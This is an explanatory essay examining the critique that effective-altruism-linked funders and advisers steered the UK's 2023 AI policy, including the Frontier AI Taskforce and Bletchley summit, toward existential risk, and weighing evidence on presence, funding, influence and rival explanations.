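# The critique that effective altruists steered UK AI policy toward existential risk

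## How did the UK government come to warn of extinction from AI in 2023?

In 2023 journalists, campaigners and some academics began to argue that people and money linked to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement, had pushed the British government into treating artificial intelligence as a threat to humanity's survival. They said that ministers had, as a result, neglected harm AI was already doing, such as biased decisions, surveillance and lost work. Supporting this argument requires separate evidence that people linked to the movement were present, that they changed policy, and that the change was a bad one.

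### The movement and its vocabulary

Effective altruism (EA) took shape around 2010. Its adherents try to use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. For many, that means preventing malaria or improving the lives of farm animals. Part of the movement prioritizes risks from advanced AI.

Coefficient Giving, the largest funder associated with EA, supports all of these. It was called Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to Coefficient Giving (2025), it has helped the couple give away over $4 billion. It compares causes by their importance (how many individuals a problem affects, and how deeply), neglectedness (how little philanthropic money they already attract) and tractability (how much further money would help). Lead poisoning ranks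 highly on these criteria. So does a danger that might kill everyone but that few donors fund research on, which is roughly how AI looked in 2015, when the organisation began its work on AI safety. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 digest of grant-makers, still ranks it as the biggest funder in the field "by far". Smaller funders include Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors and has directed $266 million to reducing AI risk since 2018, and a fund financed by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

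The term "EA-linked" can describe someone who believes in effective altruism, has received an EA grant, or works for an organisation that has received one. These ties vary widely in strength.

Longtermism, a narrower idea than effective altruism, holds that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority because the people who could live in the future may vastly outnumber those alive now. On this view, extinction would be far worse than the deaths of the present generation alone, since it would also prevent all later generations from existing, and even a small cut in its probability could be very valuable. Not every effective altruist accepts this, and nobody needs to accept it to worry about AI, since a person who expects the danger within a few decades can worry about people already alive.

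An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm, such as an AI-assisted biological attack, that humanity might well survive. Present harms come from AI already in use and include fraud and the problems the critics listed.

People in the 2023 debate often drew the line between near-term and existential risk in different places. *Sunak’s AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons* (2023), in The Irish Times, reported a television interview that June with Matt Clifford, a technology investor who was advising the prime minister on AI. Clifford counted new recipes for bioweapons and large-scale cyberattacks as "near-term" risks, which he called "pretty scary". He described existential risk as being about what happens "once we effectively create a new species" more intelligent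 than humans. His near-term risks were therefore mostly catastrophic ones, whereas a campaigner against biased hiring software would have meant something quite different by "near-term". The two could easily misunderstand each other about whether the government was dealing with near-term risks.

### A white paper that planned no new law

Until 2023, British AI policy dealt mainly with present harms and economic growth. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces that history. The paper comes from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation that works on advanced AI and is therefore not an outside observer. In 2016 a Commons committee raised concerns about bias in AI systems. In 2018 a Lords committee considered superintelligent machines but concluded that the real risks were "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature". It also suggested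 that London host a global summit on the ethical use of AI by the end of 2019. A national strategy in 2021 still focused on matters such as bias and transparency, though a section near the end proposed future work on catastrophic dangers.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a few weeks after Rishi Sunak became prime minister. His government presented its first full statement on AI regulation, the white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), to Parliament on 29 March. It set out five principles, including safety, fairness and accountability, and left existing regulators to apply them in their own sectors, with no new AI regulator. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, feared that an early law would burden businesses and wrote, "Initially, we do not intend to introduce new legislation." At most, the government expected to require regulators later to have regard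 to the principles.

The white paper did mention existential risk, which matters for dating the government's change of tone. A box on how the government would track risks across the economy gave two examples of low-probability, high-impact risks: AI biosecurity risks and "existential risks posed by artificial general intelligence", meaning AI able to match people across most intellectual work. The text now online is an August 2023 update, but its correction slip lists changes only to the consultation questions, so the passage was presumably in the original. The mention was brief and came long after the ministerial foreword, in a document mostly about growth and trust.

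On 24 April the UK Government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* gave details of a second policy, a Foundation Model Taskforce, which ministers had first mentioned in a foreign and defence policy review the month before. Foundation models are AI systems, like the one behind ChatGPT, that are trained on vast amounts of data and can be adapted to many tasks. The government modelled the Taskforce on the UK's Covid vaccine taskforce. The £100 million was to go into infrastructure and public-service procurement, to give Britain its own "sovereign" capabilities. The announcement focused on productivity, hospitals and schools, but it also covered safety. Britain would act as "a global standard bearer for AI safety", and Donelan called safety and reliability the greatest capability the country could develop. Clifford would advise until the Taskforce had a chair.

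Pressure for a tougher line was growing outside government in the same weeks. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model. The signatories included Elon Musk, the British computer scientist Stuart Russell and Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur who would soon work for Sunak. In mid-May, Russell complained that ministers still favoured a light touch although civil servants had warned that AI could pose an existential threat, according to LBC's *AI pioneer warns Government offering little defence against threat of technology* (2023). If he was right, officials were raising the subject before Sunak met the heads of the main AI companies.

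### The Downing Street meeting and the extinction statement

That meeting, on 24 May, was between Sunak and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. They discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats", according to their joint statement, the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). The rest of the statement covered guardrails, voluntary safety measures, better public services and the companies' promise to work with the Taskforce, and reaffirmed the white paper.

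The last item on that list made the news. Silicon UK reported it under the headline *Downing Street Acknowledges ‘Existential’ Risk Of AI*. The government had already acknowledged the risk in March, but this acknowledgement was far more prominent because it came from the prime minister's office after a meeting he had held.

Six days later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. All three of Sunak's visitors had signed it. So had Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists who did most to develop modern AI. IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they’re ushering in risk of extinction* (2023) reported more than 350 signatories. Neither Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with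 Hinton and Bengio and led AI research at Meta, nor Meta's leaders signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) said it was also crucial to address the harm AI was already doing, but the statement did not mention this.

TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) puts these two events in the wrong order. It cites two people with knowledge of the May meeting, who say that Sunak surprised his guests by turning to the risks and asking why they had signed a declaration comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war. That declaration was not yet public. TIME is clearly describing the 24 May meeting, because it places Sunak's 12 June speech about three weeks later. The chief executives may already have signed privately, and Sunak may have heard of the text in advance, but TIME reports neither. It is at least as likely that its sources confused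 two events less than a week apart. Either way, the published statement cannot have prompted the meeting or what the government said after it.

Accounts also differ on who brought up a summit. TIME reports that Sunak invited the three men to an event Britain was already planning for November. Ritchie and colleagues, drawing on earlier press reporting, write that the chief executives discussed the severity of existential risk with Sunak and argued that the UK could lead an international summit. Both could have happened in the same conversation.

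### From the summit plan to the AI Safety Institute

In June Sunak announced the summit, which he billed as the first on AI safety. In *PM London Tech Week speech*, on 12 June, Sunak (2023) promised to keep Britain among the world's technology capitals. He also said that the pioneers of AI were warning of dangers including "the most extreme risks of all", and that the three companies would give the government "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety.

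His staff had not yet decided what that access meant. TIME reports that the government asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, which were the companies' most valuable property. The companies refused. Officials dropped the request after finding that they could run the tests they wanted through an ordinary chat interface, and they got the companies to promise not to log what the testers did.

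Hogarth became chair of the Taskforce the same month. He had signed the pause letter and had written that spring, about the competition to build artificial general intelligence, that "we are not powerless to slow down this race." In the UK Government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, Sunak spoke first about growth and public services, then about a duty to "our children and our grandchildren" to ensure AI developed safely. Ritchie and colleagues date the Taskforce's turn towards safety to this appointment.

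The new direction was clear by 7 September, when the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) adopted that name in its first progress report. "Frontier AI" was the government's term for general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced of the day. The Taskforce's reason for the change was that more capable systems might increase threats from cyberattacks and biological weapons. Its money had been for infrastructure and procurement in April, but Hogarth now described its mission as building a research team to "evaluate risk at the frontier of AI". Ministers did not present this as a break, and a written statement on the UK Parliament website that reported the new name still described the £100 million as money to help the country adopt safe AI.

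When Hogarth arrived, he found only one frontier AI researcher in the department, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had three years' experience and had paused his PhD to join in April. Eleven weeks later, the team had more than fifty years' combined experience. Its recruits came from DeepMind, Microsoft and three AI safety organisations. One of these, the Center for AI Safety, had published the extinction statement and now also became a partner of the Taskforce. The first seven members of the advisory board included Bengio and Paul Christiano, who researches how to make AI systems do what their developers intend. Three more came from national security, including the director of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. The others were Clifford and Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges.

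Sunak gave his fullest account of the danger at the Royal Society on 26 October, the day his government published a paper on frontier AI risks that drew on intelligence assessments. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, began with chemical and biological weapons, terrorism, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse before turning to loss of control. "In the most unlikely but extreme cases," he said, "there is even the risk that humanity could lose control of AI completely", through what people sometimes call superintelligence. He used the word "extinction" only once, when quoting the May statement in full.

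Sunak immediately qualified the warning. He said this was "not a risk that people need to be losing sleep over right now", that he did not want to be alarmist, and that "some experts think it will never happen at all". He argued for acting anyway because the consequences would be incredibly serious if the risk materialised, and because leaders ought to listen when so many of the biggest AI developers were giving the warning. But he said "the UK's answer is not to rush to regulate", and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. He announced an AI Safety Institute, proposed an international panel of experts modelled on the one for climate change, and spent much of the remaining speech on supercomputers, medicine and productivity. Critics quoted in Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* still thought he gave too much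 attention to speculative catastrophes.

The summit met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Sunak had invited China despite opposition from some in his party, and it joined the United States, the European Union and others in endorsing a declaration on AI risk. On the second day he launched the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which made the Taskforce permanent and kept Hogarth as chair. According to the UK Government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the institute would test new models before and after release for everything from bias and misinformation to humanity "losing control of AI completely". The companies' cooperation remained voluntary. Peter Kyle, Labour's shadow technology minister, accepted Sunak's warnings but called him an "inaction man" prime minister who had told the public of grave dangers and then declined to bind the companies creating them.

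## What did the critics claim, and on what evidence?

The critics' argument has five steps, although few critics set out all of them: people committed to effective altruism worked in or near government (presence); donors from the movement paid for their research or their organisations (funding); ministers and officials listened to them (access); the government changed its policy because of what they said (influence); and present harms got less attention and money as a result (displacement). Each step can be true even if the next is false. A donor can pay for a think tank that ministers ignore, and an adviser can have regular meetings with a prime minister who had already made up his mind. Most of the evidence that critics published in 2023 concerns presence and funding, and they largely asserted access, influence and displacement without evidence.

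### Money and contacts in Westminster

*Effective Altruism Is Infiltrating UK Politics and It's Time We Woke Up* (Tiratelli, 2023) was an early British version of the critique. It appeared in Novara Media, a left-wing outlet, on 7 April 2023, nine days after the white paper and nearly seven weeks before Sunak met the heads of the AI companies. Tiratelli, a sociologist at University College London, had a Cabinet Office source who told him that research centres at Oxford and Cambridge had built a "revolving door" with the civil service. One of his examples was a mentoring scheme for government careers, run by a civil servant on a career break that the Centre for Effective Altruism paid for. Tiratelli did not name any official who had moved between the centres and the civil service and changed a policy.

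He also cited funding to three recipients. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank founded by two former civil servants, received over £2 million a year, much of it from Jaan Tallinn and the American author Sam Harris. The all-party parliamentary group for future generations, an informal club of MPs and peers, received £242,000 from donors including Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz. Labour for the Long Term, a new organisation, gave Wes Streeting £30,000 for a policy adviser.

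Grant records support the first two, at least in part. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists planned grants from Tallinn, in a single funding round, of $171,000 to the parliamentary group and just over $1 million to Alpenglow Group, the company behind the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. The payment to Streeting is much weaker evidence, because he was in opposition as Labour's shadow health secretary and had no part in Sunak's AI policy. Labour for the Long Term also told Tiratelli that it did not align itself with longtermism or effective altruism, though it would not name its donors.

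Tiratelli's article is useful mainly because he described this network before the government changed its tone, so he cannot have constructed it afterwards to explain the change. For the same reason, he did not claim that the network had changed AI policy, and he mentioned AI only in passing. He complained that effective altruists favour market-friendly policies, and his main example was housing. He was not hostile to the movement's giving, and disclosed that he had followed its practice of donating a tenth of income since 2014.

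On 14 September, a week after the Taskforce adopted the word "frontier", Politico published Laurie Clarke's "How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans". The headline claimed that "doomers" were influencing policy, a claim Tiratelli had not made. This account of the article relies on works that cite it, which include very little of Clarke's evidence. Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* referred readers to it for concerns about Paul Christiano's non-profit, the Alignment Research Center, and about the effect of "Silicon Valley doomers" on Sunak's agenda. The philosophy paper *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) cites Clarke when it states as background that Sunak convened the summit to address existential risks. That description of the summit's purpose is disputed. Clarke was writing seven weeks before the summit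 met, and Sunak's own list of dangers that October began with weapons, terrorism and cyberattacks.

### The Citizens on four members of the Taskforce

The Byline Times article, published in October 2023 shortly before the summit, was a version of an investigation by The Citizens, a non-profit that reports on democracy and data. It blamed the summit's agenda on "a combined influence of Big Tech and Effective Altruism philosophy". Its evidence was the careers and finances of four people. Christiano, Matt Clifford and Yoshua Bengio sat on the Taskforce's advisory board. David Krueger, a Cambridge computer scientist, was one of the Taskforce's research directors, as he told ai@cam (2023), the university's AI programme.

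| Person | Charges about effective altruism | Charges about technology companies |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Supports the movement publicly. In 2017 he was advising Open Philanthropy, and living with its executive director, when it gave $30 million to OpenAI, his employer. EA funders support his research centre. | Worked at OpenAI until 2021 and may have kept a financial interest. |
| David Krueger | Received five grants worth about $2.3 million. Helped his former institute, Mila, to get $2.4 million from Open Philanthropy. Mentored for 80,000 Hours, an EA careers service. | None |
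| Matt Clifford | None | Co-founded Entrepreneur First, an investment company. Two founders of DeepMind put money into it in 2017 and again in a £130 million round in 2022. |
| Yoshua Bengio | None | Mila, which he founded, received $10 million from Google from 2016 onwards. He advises ServiceNow, a software company that works for the British government. |

The EA charge therefore applies to two of the four. It is strongest against Christiano, who had personal, professional and financial ties to the movement. His centre was also a partner of the Taskforce. However, his links to Open Philanthropy were already public. The Citizens took them from the funder's own page about the OpenAI grant, under a heading for relationships it had to disclose.

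Byline Times wrote that Krueger had "personally received" about $2.3 million. That needs correcting, because at least three of the grants in question paid for research. The Citizens lists five grants. Open Philanthropy made two of them, worth $1 million and $250,000, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $880,000. The Long-Term Future Fund added $200,000 and the EA Foundation Fund $10,000. Open Philanthropy recommended its $250,000 grant to the University of Cambridge, over four years, to support his work on machine learning. The Survival and Flourishing Fund named his research group as the recipient. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) describes the $200,000 as money for PhD students and computing.

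The total is uncertain too. The Survival and Flourishing Fund listed its grant as $1 million, but the Long-Term Future Fund had arranged to get back the first $120,000, which leaves the $880,000 that The Citizens reported. The $1 million under Open Philanthropy's name may be a different grant, or it may be the same money counted twice, in which case the total falls to about $1.3 million. But The Citizens also left out $140,050 that Open Philanthropy recommended for a charity collaborating with Krueger.

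Research money could still create a conflict of interest, because an academic needs it almost as much as a salary. But it probably does not explain Krueger's opinions. In his Future of Life Institute profile, *David Krueger*, he writes that he got into AI because he was worried about its effects on society, "and x-risk in particular". If that is right, the donors chose him because he already agreed with them.

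Byline Times also said that effective altruism "centres on the idea of 'earning to give'", which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, made the idea famous, but it is only one way of acting on the movement's principles. Tiratelli, also a critic, more accurately defined effective altruism as using evidence to do the greatest good, together with a duty to people far away in space and time. The mistake matters here because "earning to give" describes donors, whereas Christiano and Krueger were researchers whose work donors paid for.

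Neither version of the investigation includes a reply from any of the four. The technology department did not answer Byline Times when it asked whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI, or how the department's conflict-of-interest policy worked in practice. Those were reasonable questions about a team that was going to test OpenAI's models. But The Citizens ended every profile with questions of this sort, and it inferred the influence from the four's biographies, without producing a document or witness to show that any of them had changed a decision. Bengio fits that inference poorly, because he had signed the extinction statement, yet the only EA money that The Citizens connected with him was Mila's grant, which it cited against Krueger.

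### An ideology or a business interest?

The Citizens blamed a philosophy and an industry together. These are different explanations, and other critics have tended to choose between them.

Critics objected to the philosophy before the British events. In *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (2022), Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias, argued that the movement was driving the AI research agenda and had created a race to spread harmful systems. She was writing about researchers and their funders, not governments. A year later, Orlowski (2023) extended the criticism to the British government in *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI?*, published in the online magazine Spiked. He regarded the danger as science fiction and wrote that "the weirdos have captured Westminster", backed by some $500 million from effective altruists. He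 pointed out that the 2021 national AI strategy had given existential risk three paragraphs on the last of its 62 pages. The government's emphasis did change between 2021 and 2023, but ChatGPT came out in that period, and Orlowski did not say how much of the $500 million had been spent in Britain.

The same charge later became prominent in the United States, where David Sacks, who was advising President Trump on AI, attacked a "doomer industrial complex". Open Philanthropy responded in Fortune (2025) that much of its work supports scientific progress, and that political leaders of all kinds share its view that AI carries unprecedented risks. This response defends the spending but leaves open how much influence it bought.

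The commercial explanation is that companies stand to gain from a focus on existential risk. Ministers who are thinking about superintelligence may have less time for the faults of products already on sale. Costly safety rules might also keep smaller competitors out of the market, which The Citizens called pulling up the drawbridge. The Guardian's *How the UK’s emphasis on apocalyptic AI risk helps business* (2023) made the case at the end of October. This report again relies on a second-hand account, from the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American non-profit that reproduced a passage quoting one of its own lawyers, Calli Schroeder. The passage blamed a "disproportionate focus on tech leaders' perspectives" for the belief that regulation harms innovation. Schroeder said that policymakers wrongly saw privacy and consumer protection as opposed to innovation. DW's *AI* reported similar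 worries from experts who feared that the summit would concentrate too much on self-regulation.

City AM's *Obsessing about the existential risk of god-like AI misses the point* hints at a more mundane reason for the summit's emphasis on extinction. At a round table during the Conservative Party conference, one participant said you had to say it was about "life and death" to get people to the table. The article suggested that the summit's organisers had taken this approach. If so, they stressed extinction to attract attention, which they could have done without being longtermists or friends of the industry.

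Critics have better evidence that the companies had access to the government than that effective altruists as such did. The chief executives' meeting with Sunak in May is on the public record. Ritchie and colleagues add that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft found the idea of "frontier AI" useful enough to form an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum.

The policy fits neither explanation perfectly. Someone who believes that AI might kill everyone would usually want the law to restrain the companies, while a company would rather have the government's attention without the restraint. Sunak asked for voluntary cooperation and passed no law, which fits the commercial explanation but not the drawbridge argument, which says companies wanted rules that would keep out competitors. He also set up a public team to look for dangerous abilities in the companies' models and put Ian Hogarth, who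 had called for a pause, in charge of it. That looks more like the agenda of people worried about extinction. The industry did not have a single view either, since Meta's leaders had not signed the extinction statement. The two groups also overlapped. Open Philanthropy, for example, had given OpenAI $30 million.

### The academic critique

Academic critics have paid more attention to how the movement's ideas spread. Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe the people who work on AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They studied its online forums and careers advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. In their opening example, a student joins a reading group, discovers the community's forums, takes a job building language models and keeps reading the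 community's research in the evenings. Members like this now work in companies, universities and policy organisations, so the community's ideas reach all three.

At least one funder described its aims in much the same way. When the Long-Term Future Fund explained its grant to Krueger's laboratory, the fund manager Adam Gleave wrote that such laboratories could help the field by "shifting the thinking of other more senior researchers". He also considered it a failure that so many people in AI safety had come through effective altruism, and he hoped the laboratory would recruit students from outside the movement.

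This suggests that the community could influence policy without lobbying. A British official looking for people to test a language model for dangerous abilities in 2023 would have found many of the candidates there, because the community's donors had funded work on the subject when few others did. Ahmed and colleagues say that policymakers on both sides of the Atlantic had turned to the community for solutions. But they studied how the community forms and sustains itself, so their findings don't show whether Sunak would have acted differently without it.

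Their paper belongs to a special issue of the journal First Monday on AI and power. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) reports that the issue's editors argued that the "power, wealth, and ideology" of a few industrialists limit what computer scientists can publish, which again combines the two explanations. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), written for AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that campaigns on the effects of automated systems, explains why they might go together. It criticizes the arithmetic of longtermism. Suppose a trillion people could live in the future. Cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million is then worth a million lives on average, more than almost any reform could do for people alive today. Loi and colleagues object that the probabilities in such sums are personal judgments about something without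 precedent, and that the method leaves no proper place for rights or dignity. They add that the conclusion is convenient for companies. They reason that business continues if AI stays under control and profits no longer matter if it doesn't, so worrying about extinction costs investors nothing in the near term.

This is a serious objection to anyone who sets priorities by that arithmetic, but Sunak did not do so in public. He spoke of children and grandchildren, and said he was acting because the developers themselves were giving the warning. The paper's main example of influence is also from the United States, where Open Philanthropy's fellowship scheme placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI. The paper's British example is the Alignment Project, a research fund that AISI announced in 2025, two years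 after the events in dispute.

Thorstad leaves motives aside and asks whether the fear is justified. One of the main arguments for it is that power helps with almost any goal, so advanced AI systems will tend to seek power and may end up taking it from humanity. He replies that an agent can find something useful without pursuing it by every available means. Money would help him with many of his aims, but he would not rob a bank for it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He thinks the leading arguments do not show that AI systems would lack such restraint, and that governments need stronger arguments to justify their interest in existential risk. If he is right, the case for preparing for a loss of control is weaker, but there is still as much reason to test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, because the motive in that case is the person's.

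## Did effective altruists cause the change, and would it matter if they had?

The best evidence that EA-funded organisations influenced the government comes from the organisations themselves. In its *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* (2024), the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) called itself "exceptionally well-positioned" to contribute to the Bletchley summit and the AI Safety Institute. It wrote memos for British policymakers, seconded people to the technology department and gave remarks at the summit. Former GovAI fellows have taken full-time jobs at the institute. GovAI named Open Philanthropy as its largest funder to date, and expected a new commitment from it to cover most of the next two years' costs.

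The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the think tank in Tiratelli's article, has been just as open. According to its *Our Work* (2024), much of its work at that time consisted of workshops, briefings and reports for the British government. In the months before the summit, TIME reported that Jess Whittlestone, the think tank's head of AI policy, spent much of her time advising officials. Its co-founder Angus Mercer had worked in the Department for International Development, and *Angus Mercer*, a profile from CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, lists a report he wrote with Toby Ord, a founder of effective altruism, and GovAI's Markus Anderljung. According to the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, the think tank had received over $2.8 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund by June 2022. The £4 million grant in Open Philanthropy's *The Centre for Long-Term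 Resilience* dates from August 2024, too late to have affected the summit.

Some of this advice did change policy. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, credits the think tank with getting many of its recommendations into the Ministry of Defence's AI strategy, in a profile reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Centre for Long-Term Resilience*. The ministry published that strategy in June 2022, before ChatGPT's release. But Founders Pledge also funds the think tank, and organisations write annual reports partly to impress donors. Neither GovAI nor the think tank names a decision about the Taskforce or the summit that ministers would have made differently without its advice.

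The advisers wanted stronger regulation than they got. In a 2023 paper on regulating frontier AI, GovAI researchers, Whittlestone and others considered licences for developers and enforcement powers for a regulator. Whittlestone told TIME that the summit should go beyond voluntary commitments, "not just relying on pinky promises from companies." No such law or commitments followed, so if the advisers did capture Sunak's policy, they did not make it binding on anyone.

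Open Philanthropy's chief executive made a broader claim in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger, 2024). He wrote that the organisation's grantees had contributed to the summit and that, without its work to develop the field, "policymakers would have been slower to act". He did not write that they would never have acted.

Scott Alexander, an American blogger, went further in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism* (November 2023). He listed "Helped the British government create its Frontier AI Taskforce" among the movement's achievements. He also cited, as a sign of success, Politico's accusation that effective altruists were "largely dominating" Britain's efforts to regulate advanced AI. Defenders are in an awkward position if they deny the influence while one of their best-known writers boasts of it. But Alexander gave no evidence for the British item,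 and he admitted that his list slightly conflated effective altruism with other groups worried about AI. Ministers had also launched the Taskforce to build "sovereign" capabilities, so effective altruists more plausibly helped staff and redirect it than create it.

### Counting the Taskforce's advisers and partners

The Frontier AI Taskforce's September 2023 progress report allows a rough count because it names the first seven members of the advisory board and six outside organisations. It describes two of these organisations, Redwood Research and RAND, as groups the team would be "engaging with" rather than as full partners.

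| Main tie | Advisory board | Outside organisations |
|---|---|---|
| EA-linked | Paul Christiano | ARC Evals, Center for AI Safety, Redwood Research, RAND (in part) |
| National security | Anne Keast-Butler (GCHQ), Matt Collins (deputy national security adviser), Alex van Someren (chief scientific adviser for national security) | None |
| Industry | Matt Clifford | Trail of Bits, a cybersecurity firm |
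| Other | Yoshua Bengio (academic), Helen Stokes-Lampard (doctor) | Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on how to govern technology |

Christiano belongs in the first row because of his own support for the movement and his centre's funding. ARC Evals, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, was part of that centre. Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Center* (2022), a page from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, records a grant of $1.25 million over two years. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety* (2023) records $4.0 million for that organisation in April 2023, the month before it published the extinction statement. Open Philanthropy had also funded Redwood, which researches AI safety. RAND is harder to classify because it is a large American research institution that depends mainly on government contracts, but Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation* (2023) records a gift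 of $5.5 million in April 2023 for fellowships and research on emerging technology.

Someone could reasonably classify a few of these differently. Bengio would count as EA-linked on the loosest definition because his institute had received Open Philanthropy money, which would make two of the seven. RAND could move out of the first row, leaving three of the six organisations there. A grant from an EA donor to Trail of Bits or the Collective Intelligence Project would raise the number again.

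On any of these counts, security officials outnumbered EA-linked people on the board, but EA donors had funded at least half of the organisations helping the Taskforce with its technical work. The critique is therefore stronger as an account of who designed the tests than of who sat on the board. But the technical work was also mixed. Trail of Bits was to study cybersecurity, and the Collective Intelligence Project's two founders were joining on secondment to develop "social evaluations" of models.

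This count cannot show who persuaded whom. It weights the director of GCHQ and a family doctor equally, and it leaves out Hogarth, GovAI's secondees and the Taskforce's director, Ollie Ilott, who had run the prime minister's domestic private office. It also covers only one point in time. Hogarth (2023) reported that the number of partners had reached 11 by the end of October.

The count also does not show that ministers shared the movement's aims. ARC Evals had already tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic, so a minister concerned only with national security might well have hired it too.

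### What else could have moved the government?

ChatGPT is the most plausible explanation for the timing. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience published proposals on AI policy in September 2022 and gave evidence to a parliamentary inquiry that November, but the white paper ministers produced six months after the proposals barely mentioned existential risk. Much the same people were offering advice before and after the public started using chatbots, but ministers became far more receptive afterwards. Ben Garfinkel, GovAI's director, wrote that policymakers had woken up to AI "quite abruptly", and Berger admitted that the level of public interest had surprised Open Philanthropy.

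Downing Street probably wouldn't have been talking about existential threats in May 2023 without ChatGPT. But every other government had seen ChatGPT too, and Britain was the first to respond with a safety summit and a state institute for testing models. Open Philanthropy's early grant to OpenAI gave the effective altruism movement some part in the company's history, though Microsoft's billions mattered far more to ChatGPT.

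The scientists' warnings would probably have reached ministers anyway. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers, and Bengio had signed the pause letter in March. Both were famous long before effective altruism existed. But EA money helped pay for the organisation that gathered such people's signatures on a one-sentence statement. Berger counts that statement among his grantees' successes, and Sunak could cite it as an authority in October. Bengio's role grew at the summit, where participants agreed to support a "State of the Science" report that he would chair, with a British secretariat, according to the Institute for Government.

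The heads of the AI companies could offer access to their models, which scientists and think tanks could not. According to Ritchie and colleagues, the company heads also argued for a British summit. Sunak could hardly have held this summit or promised early testing if they had refused to take part. Their influence is difficult to separate from that of effective altruism, because Alexander lists helping to found Anthropic among the movement's achievements. But the companies would have had commercial reasons to want a friendly government even without any donors.

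The Financial Times published Hogarth's essay against the race to "God-like AI" in April 2023, and Sunak's government appointed him two months later, knowing his views. The essay is therefore better evidence of what Downing Street wanted by then than of why it wanted it, although his appointment clearly affected what the Taskforce did next. The Citizens did not include him in its profiles of people with supposed conflicts of interest.

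The evidence that two other Westminster networks were decisive is weaker. The Tony Blair Institute, the former prime minister's think tank, called for a national laboratory to test AI safety in June 2023, but by then Sunak had already met the chief executives and funded the Taskforce. The $636,000 grant recorded in Good Ventures' *Tony Blair Institute for Global Change* (2024) came a year after the summit, so it cannot explain the institute's earlier views. Dominic Cummings, Boris Johnson's chief adviser until late 2020, had championed ARIA, the research agency that Clifford chaired. His preference for small expert teams may have influenced the Taskforce, which called itself "a start-up inside government". But that would explain the Taskforce's design better than it would explain its fear of AI, and Cummings had left Downing Street more than two years before the Taskforce was set up.

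The influence of the security services is a more serious rival explanation. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, attended the first day of the Bletchley summit. His *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, published by the Blavatnik School of Government, describes three camps there. "Doomers" feared extinction. Optimists, prominently Meta, thought the downsides fairly mild. Martin counted himself among the "securo-pragmatists", who see a series of separate and manageable problems, including cyberattacks and easier access to biological weapons. He wrote that doomerism dominated some discussions, "but by no means all".

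Except for loss of control, the dangers in Sunak's October speech were ones a security official would have listed without help from longtermists. But EA-funded advisers were also advising the government on security. In August, Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues (2023) published a joint briefing for the government from the Alan Turing Institute's security centre and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR). Founders Pledge says the 2023 Biological Security Strategy included CLTR's recommendations.

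Sunak's own ambition was another cause. Martin called the summit "something of a coup" for him, because at the height of the Brexit crisis few people would have bet on the world letting Britain lead on AI. Sunak's ambition explains why there was a summit and why it was in Britain, and nothing suggests that effective altruists gave him the idea of seeking a bigger role abroad. It explains less about the summit's subject, since he could have held one on AI and public services, or on bias, as the Lords committee had more or less suggested in 2018.

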